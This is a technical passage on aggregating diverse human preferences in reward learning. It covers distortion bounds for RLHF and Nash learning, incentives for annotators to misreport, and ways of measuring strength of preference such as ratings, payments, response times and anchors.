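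*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits the gap between a reward model's average loss and the lowest loss possible for a model given every win rate into exactly two parts. The embedding loss comes from answers that the features don't distinguish. The agreement cost comes from win rates that can't be reduced to one score per answer. As features become richer, the embedding loss can fall while the agreement cost rises.

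In the example with A, B and C, the best fit is an even split on every pair, with or without the extra feature, and the excess loss is 0.057 per comparison in both cases. Adding the feature changes that loss from entirely embedding loss to entirely agreement cost.

Dong and colleagues conclude that a representation can have too many features as well as too few. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets (ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers), the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The decomposition alone can't explain why loss rises beyond that number. With unlimited data and a freely chosen scoring function, an extra feature can't raise the lowest achievable loss, because the model doesn't have to use it. The rise therefore probably reflects limited data or imperfect training. The experiments measure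 how well a reward predicts choices, not how much people lose when a policy follows it.

### Measuring the loss

Voting theorists measure people's losses by distortion. This is the best average utility that any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy a method delivers, in the worst case over all populations. A method with a distortion of 2 always delivers at least half of the best possible average utility, but no larger fraction is guaranteed.

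Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate this ratio for methods that learn from comparisons. They assume that each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with the same choice sharpness η, and that the number of labels is unlimited, so the only obstacle is that people want different things.

Some loss is unavoidable even then. Suppose η is 4.6, so that people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of comparisons. Answer A is worth 1 to 2.3% of users, who get nothing from any other answer. The other 97.7% get nothing from A and 0.01 from each of the other answers. Their slight preference against A cancels the strong preference of the few who want it, so every pair of answers splits evenly and the labels don't distinguish A from the rest. With many answers to choose from, a method would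 find A only by luck. It would deliver an average utility of about 0.01, when A would have given 0.023.

By this argument, no method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

RLHF has a worse guarantee. Without a KL penalty, it always produces the answer with the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion is at most the square of this expression. They also prove that it is at least (1 − o(1))η, where o(1) shrinks to zero as η grows. DPO has the same distortion in their model, because the policy can take any form.

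| Choice sharpness, η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The bounds get worse as annotators become more reliable, because reliable choices reveal less about how much people care. The same bounds apply to chatbot rankings such as Arena's, which also come from fitting one set of Bradley-Terry scores to everyone's votes.

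### What the range from 0 to 1 assumes

Distortion is based on average utility, so everyone's utilities have to be on a common scale. To say that A is better in the example, we have to treat one person's gain of 1 as worth a hundred gains of 0.01 to other people. Limiting utilities to between 0 and 1 also means that nobody has more than one unit at stake. If the students who needed the Pell Grant information could gain 1,000 units while everyone else's stakes stayed within one unit, the bounds wouldn't hold.

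Ratios of utilities are also meaningful only if the zero point is meaningful. An average utility of 0.02 is twice an average of 0.01. Adding half a unit to everyone's utility for every answer would change nobody's choices, but the averages would become 0.52 and 0.51, which differ by only about 2%. The difference between them would still be 0.01, but distortion is a ratio, so it would change.

Another strong assumption is that everyone has the same choice sharpness. It implies that two people who choose equally consistently between two answers have the same amount at stake, which is false for Carla, who had a mild preference, and Dev, who had a strong one. Gölz and colleagues therefore show how much a method can lose even when we assume a common scale and that everyone's choices relate to it in the same way.

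### How limits on the policy make the loss larger

In practice, developers keep the policy close to its starting model, and this constraint can make RLHF's distortion grow exponentially with η. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, and the table shows a version of it with η = 4.6.

| | Value to 96% of people | Value to 4% of people | Average value | Share of wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
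| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 | 4.6% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 4.9% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.96 | – |

C is by far the best answer, and it makes up almost the whole pool from which the developer draws pairs. When A or B appears in a pair, the other answer is therefore nearly always C. B wins slightly more of these comparisons than A does, because of the 4% who love it, so it gets a higher reward.

This does harm only if the policy cannot produce C. Suppose the starting model writes A half the time, B the other half, and C almost never. The limit on how far the policy may move then keeps C rare but lets the policy shift freely between A and B. RLHF shifts it to B, which is worth a fifth as much as A on average. With η = 10 and a much smaller minority, the same construction makes A worth hundreds of times as much as B.

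The example depends on a large mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model writes. Developers often draw the compared answers from the starting model itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can get in that case. They prove that the distortion can be arbitrarily large, even at a fixed η, if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in a pair independently of each other. This could matter for Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often.

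### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lowest distortion that any method can guarantee, (1/2 + o(1))η, or about η/2 for large η. It trains a policy to win comparisons against other policies, without first giving each answer a score. The method is easiest to understand when majorities form a cycle, as they do when 40% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B.

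| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 65% | 40% | 0.525 |
| B | 35% | – | 75% | 0.55 |
| C | 60% | 25% | – | 0.425 |

A pooled reward ranks B first, so RLHF without a KL penalty always produces B. A policy that always produced A would beat it in 65% of comparisons, but would lose to one that always produced C, which would lose to B.

Nash learning treats this as a game between two policies. Each writes an answer, a randomly chosen annotator picks one, and each policy is trained to win as often as possible. In the example, if a policy writes A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, no rival can win more than half of the comparisons against it on average. Against a rival that always writes A, the policy wins 50% of comparisons when it also writes A (counting identical answers as half a win), 35% when it writes B and 60% when it writes C. The weighted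 average is 0.5 · 50% + 0.2 · 35% + 0.3 · 60% = 50%. The policy also wins half the time against a rival that always writes B or always writes C, and therefore against any mixture of the three.

Voting theorists call such a mixture a maximal lottery. Germain Kreweras introduced the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in the 1980s. The game has a solution for any set of win rates, so the method works even when the win rates can't be explained by giving each answer a single score. If one answer beats all the others, the solution is to produce that answer every time.

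Real models can write too many answers for a developer to solve the game directly. A developer can instead train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then let the policy compete against versions of itself. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers can apply a KL penalty to both players to keep the solution near the starting model.

Nash learning has low distortion because no rival can beat its policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Winning half of the comparisons against that best policy doesn't guarantee equal utility, because choices respond more to small gains than to large ones. At η = 4.6, small gains raise the chance of being chosen at a rate of 1.15 per unit of utility, whereas a gain of one whole unit raises it by 0.49. The best policy's average utility can therefore be at most about 2.3 times that of Nash learning's policy, which is the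 ratio of these numbers. The argument for RLHF uses this step twice, because it compares both policies with the pool of answers instead of with each other. Nash learning's guarantee also holds for any comparison pool, starting model or limit on how far the policy can move. In the case where RLHF chose B over A, Nash learning would choose A, which wins 70% of direct comparisons with B.

Nash learning still counts votes, so if everyone chose reliably in the Pell Grant example and there were no KL penalty, it would leave out the grant information no matter how much the minority needed it. The distortion guarantee wouldn't prevent this, because it weakens without limit as choices become more reliable. No method can do better in the worst case with the same preference data, so this limitation comes as much from the data as from the method.

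In a cycle, the policy also gives users different answers at random. An annotator who ranks the answers A, B, C gets her favourite half of the time and her least favourite 30% of the time. A user might reasonably want a better reason than chance for the answer she receives. Adding exact copies of an answer doesn't change how often each view appears in the policy's answers, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding near-duplicates can.

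### Reasons to misreport

Nash learning can also reward dishonest labels. Suppose Ana values answers A, B and C at 9, 8 and 1, and the two other labelers rank them B, C, A and C, A, B. If all three are honest, each answer wins one majority vote and loses one, so the policy writes each a third of the time, for an average value to Ana of 6. If she pretends to prefer B to A, B beats both other answers and the policy always writes B, which she values at 8. Ben ranks the answers as Ana does but values them at 9, 2 and 1, so in her place the same lie would reduce his average from 4 to 2. Whether the lie helps therefore depends on how strongly a person prefers one answer to another, which the labels don't record.

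Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every rule for choosing a single winner either lets one person decide or sometimes rewards someone for misreporting, provided that three or more options can win and people can hold any ranking. More detailed labels don't remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose three annotators say how often a model should be gentle rather than blunt about a poem, and the developer uses the average. Two want 50% and the third wants 80%, so honest reports give 60%. By reporting 100%, the third annotator raises the average to 67%. If the other two respond by reporting 25% each, the average falls to 50%, and the third annotator's real opinion no longer affects the result.

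*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for people who pursue their own interests. In its model, annotators give a probability for each answer instead of choosing one, and the developer combines their reports to maximise a measure of total welfare. Each annotator also bears a cost for her report, set so that honesty is her best strategy whatever the others do.

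A familiar rule of this kind charges people for the loss their report causes everyone else. Someone who exaggerates moves the result closer to what she wants but pays more than the change is worth to her. The rule requires measuring everyone's gains and losses in the same unit as the payment. If that unit is money, a dollar has to be worth the same to each annotator, or richer annotators can buy more influence. Discouraging dishonest labels this way therefore requires the comparison between people that ordinal labels were supposed to avoid.

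Hired annotators have little to gain from misreporting and may be more tempted to save effort. Companies whose models appear in a public ranking have a stronger incentive to manipulate the votes.

### Losses by group

An average over the whole population can hide a large loss to a small group. Suppose two equally common types of user want different answers, and each gets a utility of 1 from their own favourite and 0 from the other. Every policy that treats the two types alike then has an average utility of 0.5. Always giving the first type's favourite has the same average as an even mixture, but it leaves the second type with 0. If the policy can vary with the user's type, everyone can get 1.

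In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) ask how well a policy can serve every group at once when it knows which groups a user belongs to. The groups can overlap, so one user might be a teenager, a Spanish speaker and a programmer. Training a separate policy for every combination would split the data too thinly, since ten groups can produce over a thousand combinations.

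Groupwise learning from human feedback keeps one probability distribution over answers for each group. When a user arrives, it combines the distributions of all her groups, asks her for a single comparison, and updates them. As labels accumulate, every group gets the distortion guarantee that Nash learning gives the whole population, measured against the best single distribution for that group. The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but a group half the size needs about twice as many labels.

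When group membership is unrelated to what people want, no method can improve on this guarantee in the worst case. If almost everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, the group's distortion approaches 1, provided the policy is allowed to move far enough to give that answer. The method therefore helps most when the developer chooses groups whose members agree, but someone who is in the minority in every group she belongs to may still lose out.

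Brodkey and colleagues also measured losses using real people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained policies on these comparisons, and tested the policies on held-out ratings. With ordinary Nash learning, the distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.28, meaning that group got about 78% of the average rating it could have had. With the groupwise method, the distortion averaged 1.08, or about 93% of the achievable rating. A parallel test on six answers to one question used ratings generated by a language model, so that test adds no evidence about people.

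These losses are much smaller than the exponential losses in the theorems, which come from populations designed to produce them. But the options here were only four coffees, and people who disagreed about medical or religious questions could have far more at stake. The choices were also simulated to follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the figure of 1.28 depends on treating the ratings as utilities on a common scale.

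## Can strength of preference be measured and compared across people?

Pooled choices can't reveal average utility, because very different populations can produce the same labels. Besides collecting choices, developers could ask annotators to rate each answer or say how much they would pay for the better one, record how long each choice takes, or ask whether an answer meets a fixed standard. Each measure adds information about how much a person cares. To pool these measurements, a developer also has to make an assumption about how the same measurement relates to strength of preference in different people.

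### Ratings and graded preferences

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both ratings and graded preferences for the same answers. Annotators rated each of two answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then compared the two on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to +3 (second answer much better). They could reject both answers as invalid but couldn't declare a tie.

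The ratings train a regression model, which predicts the rating and minimises the squared error. Its best prediction is the average, so if three people rate an answer 5, 5 and 2, the model should predict 4. The graded preferences train a Bradley-Terry model, with one of three losses. Write Δ for the winner's score minus the loser's, and m for the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3:

| Version | Loss | Effect of a stronger preference |
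|---|---|---|
| Regular | −ln σ(Δ) | None |
| Margin | −ln σ(Δ − m) | Demands a larger gap |
| Scaled | −m · ln σ(Δ) | Counts the label m times |

Wang and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The regression model trained on helpfulness scored 93.0. The regular and margin versions both scored 91.5, and the scaled version scored 92.7. Training the regression model further with the scaled loss raised its score to 93.7. They conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters little, as long as training makes full use of the recorded strength of preference.

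RewardBench checks only which answer a model scores higher, so the results suggest that graded labels help a model rank answers correctly. They don't show that one person's "much better" is worth three times another person's "slightly better".

The scaled loss relies on that ratio whenever people disagree. If 80 annotators slightly prefer A and 20 much prefer B, the loss counts 80 votes for A and 60 for B, which reduces the fitted gap from 1.39 to 0.29. In the Pell Grant example, where 80% of users lost one unit and 20% gained ten, the grant information would still lose by 80 to 60, because a three-step scale can't record a ratio of ten.

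The published dataset contains few conflicts of this kind. As with the HelpSteer2 ratings, the team kept only the three labels per pair that agreed most. It then dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three differed by more than two points, and the 22% on which their rounded average was zero. Suppose four annotators slightly prefer an answer without the grant information and a fifth much prefers the one with it. The team would keep three of the four matching labels and discard the fifth annotator's label.

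People also use rating scales in different ways, which survey researchers call response styles. Some use the ends of a scale freely, and others rarely leave the middle. If Hana rates three answers 1, 3 and 5 and Ivo rates them 2, 3 and 4, Ivo may see smaller differences between the answers, or he may avoid extreme numbers. Differences in scale use don't show when people only choose the better of two answers, but they do when people are asked how much better it is.

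In HelpSteer2-Preference, the graded preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the differences in helpfulness ratings. But the annotators gave both labels in the same task, so the correlation mostly shows that they were consistent with themselves. Ratings also missed some small preferences. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases.

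### What normalising each annotator erases

A common way to correct for response styles is to normalise each annotator's ratings by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Hana's and Ivo's ratings then both become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This removes a distortion if Ivo was only avoiding extreme numbers, but it doubles his influence if he cared half as much as Hana about the differences. His ratings are the same in either case, so they aren't enough to decide whether to normalise.

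Normalising can reverse a decision about strong minority preferences. Suppose each user in the Pell Grant example judges that pair of answers and nine others, with one unit at stake on each of the other nine. A majority user's judgements all have size 1, so dividing by their typical size (the root mean square) changes nothing. A student who needs the grant has one judgement of size 10 and nine of size 1. The typical size of her judgements is 3.3, so normalising shrinks her ten units to about three. Mentioning the grant added 1.2 units per user on average before normalising, but takes away 0.2 afterwards.

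Normalising applies a principle about how much each person should count, but doesn't measure how much each person cares. Some people may still consider it fair because it resembles giving everyone the same number of points to spread over the questions, so nobody gains influence by caring more about everything or by exaggerating.

The result also depends on which pairs an annotator sees. If one person compares only near-identical answers and another compares safe medical advice with dangerous advice, normalising makes their preferences look equally strong.

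### Willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, show that rankings leave out important information even when only one person's preferences matter. Suppose one policy gives a better answer to a medical question and another writes a better limerick. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and the other about limericks. They would produce identical labels, so any method that learns from those labels must choose the same policy for both, and one of them will get the policy she likes less.

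Bradley-Terry scores don't solve this problem. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers one without a dangerous medical error, so correcting either one raises an answer's score by a similar amount.

Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Five annotators, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, gave more than 25,000 of these judgements, which make up the CardinalPrefs dataset. Some judgements valued the improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1 instead of in money. The annotators said that stating an amount made each label take 6% to 10% longer.

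The training method, cardinal DPO, works like DPO but aims at the stated amount. If w is the amount, the loss is

loss = (β · [ln(π(w⁺|x)/π₀(w⁺|x)) − ln(π(l|x)/π₀(l|x))] − w)²

where w⁺ is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. IPO uses a similar squared loss, but gives every label the same target of 1/(2β) for the difference in log-ratios. Here the target is w/β, so an improvement worth four times as much gets a target four times as large. If several people judge the same pair, the best fit is their average amount.

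Whitfill and Slocum tested the method on pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts. An annotator compared the answers to each prompt, stated her amounts, and then said which policy she preferred overall. Cardinal DPO favoured her preferred policy in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which cardinal DPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16. These counts overlap because either policy counted as right if the annotator was indifferent, which apparently happened in 12 cases. In the other 36, cardinal DPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

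This is good evidence that the amounts measure trade-offs between prompts that choices don't. However, an annotator who had just stated three amounts may have made her overall choice fit them. The researchers had also piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, which can exaggerate an effect.

The evidence from training a full language model is weaker. When a reward model supplied simulated preferences, cardinal DPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO. With the amounts people stated in CardinalPrefs, cardinal DPO and DPO ranked the preferred answer higher in 51.6% and 51.1% of held-out pairs, both close to chance. Weighting pairs by those amounts raised the figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, cardinal DPO won 5.9% of comparisons and DPO won 3.8%.

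### Is a dollar worth the same to everyone?

Suppose Jade earns $20,000 a year and Kofi earns $200,000. Jade would pay $2 to get answer a instead of answer b, and Kofi would pay $10 to get answer b instead of answer a. In dollars, answer b wins by $8. But if satisfaction grows with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, a dollar matters ten times as much to Jade as to Kofi. Her $2 then counts as much as $20 of his, so her preference for answer a is twice as strong as his for answer b.

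The objection matters little when comparing one person's own preferences, since paying a few dollars hardly changes what the next dollar is worth to her. Whitfill and Slocum need only this weaker assumption for their proof, because they set out to learn a single preference, the developer's. The objection is serious for comparisons between people, and correcting for income doesn't fully answer it, because the correction assumes that the same curve relates income to satisfaction for everyone. Robbins said we can't justify that step by observation.

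A developer might still draw some conclusions from partial comparisons, as Sen suggested. If we accept only that a dollar from Jade matters between one and ten times as much as a dollar from Kofi, then $2 from her outweighs $1 from him, but we can't tell whether it outweighs $10 from him.

Whitfill and Slocum pool their five annotators by dividing each person's amounts by her own standard deviation. They argue that this loses nothing, because multiplying all of a person's utilities by a constant doesn't change which policy she prefers. But this justifies only multiplying the whole reward by one constant. Using a different constant for each annotator changes their relative influence, which is harmless only if all five are estimating the same preferences in different units. It's impossible to tell from the training data whether they were, since only one person judged each pair. On a small separate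 set, the annotators agreed about 67% of the time.

If Kofi states larger amounts than Jade only because he is richer, normalising removes the difference. But it also removes any difference in how much they care, so money is no longer a common unit. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work could instead measure strength of preference with payments from a fixed budget or choices between lotteries. A fixed budget also equalises people's total influence. Lotteries, like the coin toss that separated Ana from Ben, would show which of a person's own preferences are stronger, but not whether Ana's are stronger than Ben's.

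### Response time

People tend to decide faster when they strongly prefer one option. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to estimate a population's average preference from anonymous choices, even if each person makes only one.

In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person's impression moves up and down at random while she compares answers a and b, with a steady drift v equal to her utility for a minus her utility for b. She picks a when the impression reaches an upper boundary h, and b when it reaches −h. A cautious person has a high boundary, so she takes longer and chooses more reliably. The probability that she picks a is σ(2hv), which is the Bradley-Terry model with a choice sharpness of 2h.

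Response times can distinguish between people whose choices look alike. Carla had a mild preference and a sharpness of 2, Dev had a preference four times as strong and a sharpness of 0.5, and both chose option a 88% of the time. In this model, the average time to decide is (h/v) · tanh(hv), which gives 0.76 time units for Carla and 0.05 for Dev, so Dev decides 16 times as fast.

To estimate the average utility difference, Echenique and colleagues give each choice a weight that depends on its response time. They count the weight as positive if the person picked a and negative if she picked b, and take the average. With a boundary of 1, the weights are:

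| Time taken | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

A single weight is a poor estimate of one person's preference, but Echenique and colleagues prove that the average weight is correct for any mixture of preferences if everyone has the same known boundary. A few fast choices can therefore outweigh many slow ones, so a minority with strong preferences could prevail.

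The boundary h is normally unknown, so the method estimates it from the fastest choices. It averages exp(−λt) over all response times t, using a large λ so that slow choices contribute little. The negative logarithm of this average, divided by √(2λ), approaches h as λ and the number of choices grow together at suitable rates. A refinement compares the averages at λ and 4λ to reduce the error. With unlimited data, the method finds the answer with the highest average utility, so its distortion is 1.

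In simulations, the response-time estimate kept improving with more choices, while the error of a pooled Bradley-Terry model levelled off. Echenique and colleagues also used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller payment today and $10 later. They fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices to get that person's weights on money and delay, averaged these weights, and tried to recover the average from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the response-time method came within about 4 degrees of the direction of the average weights, and the pooled Bradley-Terry model came within about 6 or 7 degrees.

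This test doesn't establish that response time makes strength of preference comparable across people. A Bradley-Terry fit measures utility multiplied by choice sharpness, so averaging the fits of 98 people already assumes a common scale.

### Reading speed, caution and noise

Choosing between two payments takes little reading, but comparing two chatbot answers can take minutes. In the study of diverging preferences, the two answers about gold and silver necklaces totaled 409 words. Someone who reads 200 words a minute needs about two minutes to read them, and someone who reads 300 needs about 80 seconds. Reading speed alone would therefore make their response times differ by about 40 seconds, even if their preferences were the same.

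Echenique and colleagues show how to estimate and subtract a reading delay that is the same for every choice. They leave delays that vary unpredictably between people to future work. They suggest accounting for answer length by adding a term to the drift. But such a term pushes the choice towards one answer, whereas extra reading delays the choice whichever answer the person chooses.

Differences in caution are also a serious problem, because the estimated boundary approaches the lowest one in the population. Suppose half of the annotators have a boundary of 1 and half have a boundary of 2. The method would treat everyone's boundary as 1 and count a slight preference in the more cautious half at about a tenth of its real size. People who click without reading make this worse, since their fast choices get large weights and also lower the estimated boundary.

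Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as people who use the same interface. This helps if caution is similar within each group, but one choice per person isn't enough to estimate a separate boundary for each person.

Even perfect timing data would not determine the unit in which a person's utility is measured. If we double her utility differences, her decision boundary and the random movement of her impression, her choices and response times stay the same. The method gets a common unit by assuming that everyone's impressions are equally noisy. Thurstone's scale had the same limitation.

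### Anchors: judging answers against fixed standards

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) starts with a reward model that gives each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, as in the distributional model described earlier. As with Bradley-Terry scores, comparisons alone don't determine the zero point or the unit of these numbers.

Their solution adds two questions about each answer: is it above a low threshold τ₁, and is it above a high threshold τ₂? We can think of these as "acceptable" and "good". Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on a standard normal curve that correspond to the shares answering yes. Then

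s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s · z₁

Suppose the thresholds for "acceptable" and "good" are −1 and 1, and 84% of people call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good. Then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 2 and r = 1. If 98% had called it acceptable and still 50% good, r would still be 1 but s would be about 1, because people would disagree less about the answer.

These calculations assume that everyone puts the thresholds in the same place. The next table shows what happens when a whole group of annotators places them differently but values the answer the same way, with a true mean of 1 and a true standard deviation of 2.

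| Where the group places the thresholds | Call it acceptable | Call it good | Estimated mean | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1, as the developer assumes | 84% | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 69% | 31% | 0 | 2 |
| −1 and 3 | 84% | 16% | 0 | 1 |

The group in the second row is stricter, so every answer it judges looks one unit worse. The group in the third row reserves "good" for exceptional answers, which halves the differences between the answers it judges. If strictness varies from person to person within a group, the formula treats that variation as disagreement about the answer, even if everyone values the answer equally.

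The anchor labels came from AI systems, so the experiments don't test how people place thresholds. Fang and colleagues scored answers with an existing reward model or with one of two DeepSeek models, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. They then trained reward models on these labels and on annotators' votes from datasets such as MultiPref.

Anchors raised the RewardBench accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%, depending on which system supplied the labels. Some of this gain may come from the stronger systems' judgement. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 59.3%, slightly above one anchored model's 58.2%. The method also coped well with randomly corrupted anchor labels in simulations, but this doesn't show that it can handle a consistently strict group,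 whose errors aren't random.

Developers can also use the standard deviation to penalise answers that divide people. Fang and colleagues picked the best of several answers by scoring each at a percentile of its reward distribution. A low percentile worked better than higher ones, according to the reward model they treated as the truth. The Pell Grant information has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4, so its 25th percentile is about −1.8 if the distribution is normal. Ranking by that percentile would leave the information out, even if every gain and loss were measured correctly.

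### What equal readings assume

| Measure | Information it adds | What a developer assumes when two people give the same reading |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | A level for each answer | They use the scale in the same way |
| Graded preferences | A rough size for each preference | "Much better" means the same gap to both |
| Normalised ratings or payments | Relative strength within one person | Both care equally, on the whole, about the pairs they judged |
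| Willingness to pay | Trade-offs between prompts | A dollar is worth the same to both |
| Response time | How quickly a preference decides the choice | Both have the same caution, reading time and noise |
| Anchors | A level and a spread for each answer | Both put the thresholds in the same place |

None of the four studies behind these measures tests whether two people with equal readings have equally strong preferences. Whitfill and Slocum come closest to validating a measure directly, but they compare each annotator's amounts only with her own overall choice.

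A developer could ask the same people to rate the same pairs, name sums of money and choose between lotteries, time their decisions, and check whether the same people appear to have strong preferences on each measure. If the measures disagreed, at least one would be a poor guide to differences between people. Agreement would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a confident person might give extreme ratings, name large sums and decide quickly without having stronger preferences.

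## Can a model be trained without assuming one shared preference?

A developer who can't put everyone's preferences on one scale could train a model to represent several preferences separately. This requires knowing which preferences came from the same person, and pooled data don't include that information.

### What anonymous labels can't show

Suppose annotators in Leeds and York compare pieces of feedback on a poem. In Leeds, half of them want gentle, short feedback and half want blunt, long feedback. In York, half want gentle, long feedback and half want blunt, short feedback. Everyone cares as much about tone as about length.

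| What the developer records | Leeds | York |
|---|---|---|
| Share who choose gentle over blunt, at the same length | 50% | 50% |
| Share who choose short over long, in the same tone | 50% | 50% |
| Share who choose gentle, among people who also choose short | 100% | 0% |
| Share who pick "gentle and long" when "gentle and short" and "blunt and long" are also on offer | 0% | 50% |

With one anonymous comparison per person, the two towns look the same. A developer who wanted to train a gentle model and a blunt model for Leeds wouldn't know which of them should write at length. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that collecting more such labels doesn't help. If half of a population has exactly the opposite taste to the other half, every comparison splits evenly, whatever the tastes are.

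The last two rows of the table show that the developer can tell the towns apart by linking two comparisons by the same person, or by asking each person to pick the best of three answers. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use linked labels to estimate how much people differ. They train a model to predict how often one person picks the second answer in both of two comparisons. If everyone picks answer b half of the time, a person who sees the same pair twice picks b both times in 25% of cases. If half of the people pick b 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time, the figure is 41%. Shirali and colleagues prove that, without information about who gave each label, no method that minimises an average loss over the labels can reliably estimate this variation. Most practical training methods minimise such a loss.

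Some existing data link several choices to the same person. Each InstructGPT ranking does this, but splitting a ranking into anonymous pairs removes the link.

### When two comparisons or three answers are enough

Chidambaram and colleagues assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as warmth and length, and that the person's weights stay the same for every prompt. They also assume that choices among three answers follow an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. If the answers vary enough in their features, a theorem that Fox and colleagues published in 2012 implies that researchers can identify how the weights vary across the population by having a very large number of people each choose once among three answers.

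The developer learns only the product of each person's weights and her choice sharpness. Carla, who had a mild preference and chose carefully, would therefore look the same as Dev, who had a strong preference and chose carelessly.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with two comparisons per person. It also shows that one comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. This seems to contradict the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues that pooled comparisons can't reveal average utility in general.

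The results are compatible because Ge and colleagues make stronger assumptions. They represent each person's taste as an arrow whose direction shows how she trades one feature against another. Each comparison shows which side of a line the arrow lies on. If a developer asks about every possible trade-off and averages the directions people choose, the result points in the same direction as the average arrow. Opposite arrows cancel, so Leeds and York still look the same, but a developer could tell them apart with two linked comparisons.

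The method also sets the length of every arrow to one, so people with stronger preferences don't count for more. As with normalised ratings, this can reverse the result when a minority has a strong preference, as in the Pell Grant example. One comparison per person can identify the average taste because the scaling already sets how people's preferences compare.

Ge and colleagues show that a single graded comparison can replace the two linked ones. An annotator reports whether her preference exceeds some threshold, such as "much better" on a rating scale, and that threshold has to mean the same thing to everyone.

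All of these results also depend on people having preferences to report. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether observed disagreement reflects lasting differences, indifference hidden by a forced choice, or both. Linked labels can expose people who pick at random, because their choices aren't correlated. But someone who is indifferent and always picks the longer answer would look like someone who prefers long answers. Allowing annotators to declare a tie would help distinguish the two.

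### A range of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which works with ordinary anonymous comparisons. Like the distributional model of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, it predicts a range of values for each answer instead of one score. In one version, each answer has a mean r and a standard deviation s, and the loss for a label that prefers w to l is

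loss = −ln Φ((r(w) − r(l)) / √(s(w)² + s(l)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.

The model can detect a divisive answer from its results against clearly better and clearly worse answers. Suppose a bad answer has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A mediocre answer with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation beats the bad answer 99.8% of the time. A divisive answer with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 beats the bad answer only 74% of the time. If every comparison splits evenly, as in Leeds and York, the means are equal and the loss is the same for any standard deviations, so the model can't distinguish strong disagreement from indifference.

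Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators had judged about half of the pairs by helpfulness and the rest by harmlessness, but the model didn't know which criterion applied to which pair. The researchers measured how much of the variation in predicted values came from differences between answers:

share explained = variance of r across answers / (variance of r across answers + average of s²)

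The remaining variation comes from different judgements of the same answer. A second version of the model assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values instead of using a normal curve.

| Labels used for training | Share explained, mean and standard deviation | Share explained, fixed values |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

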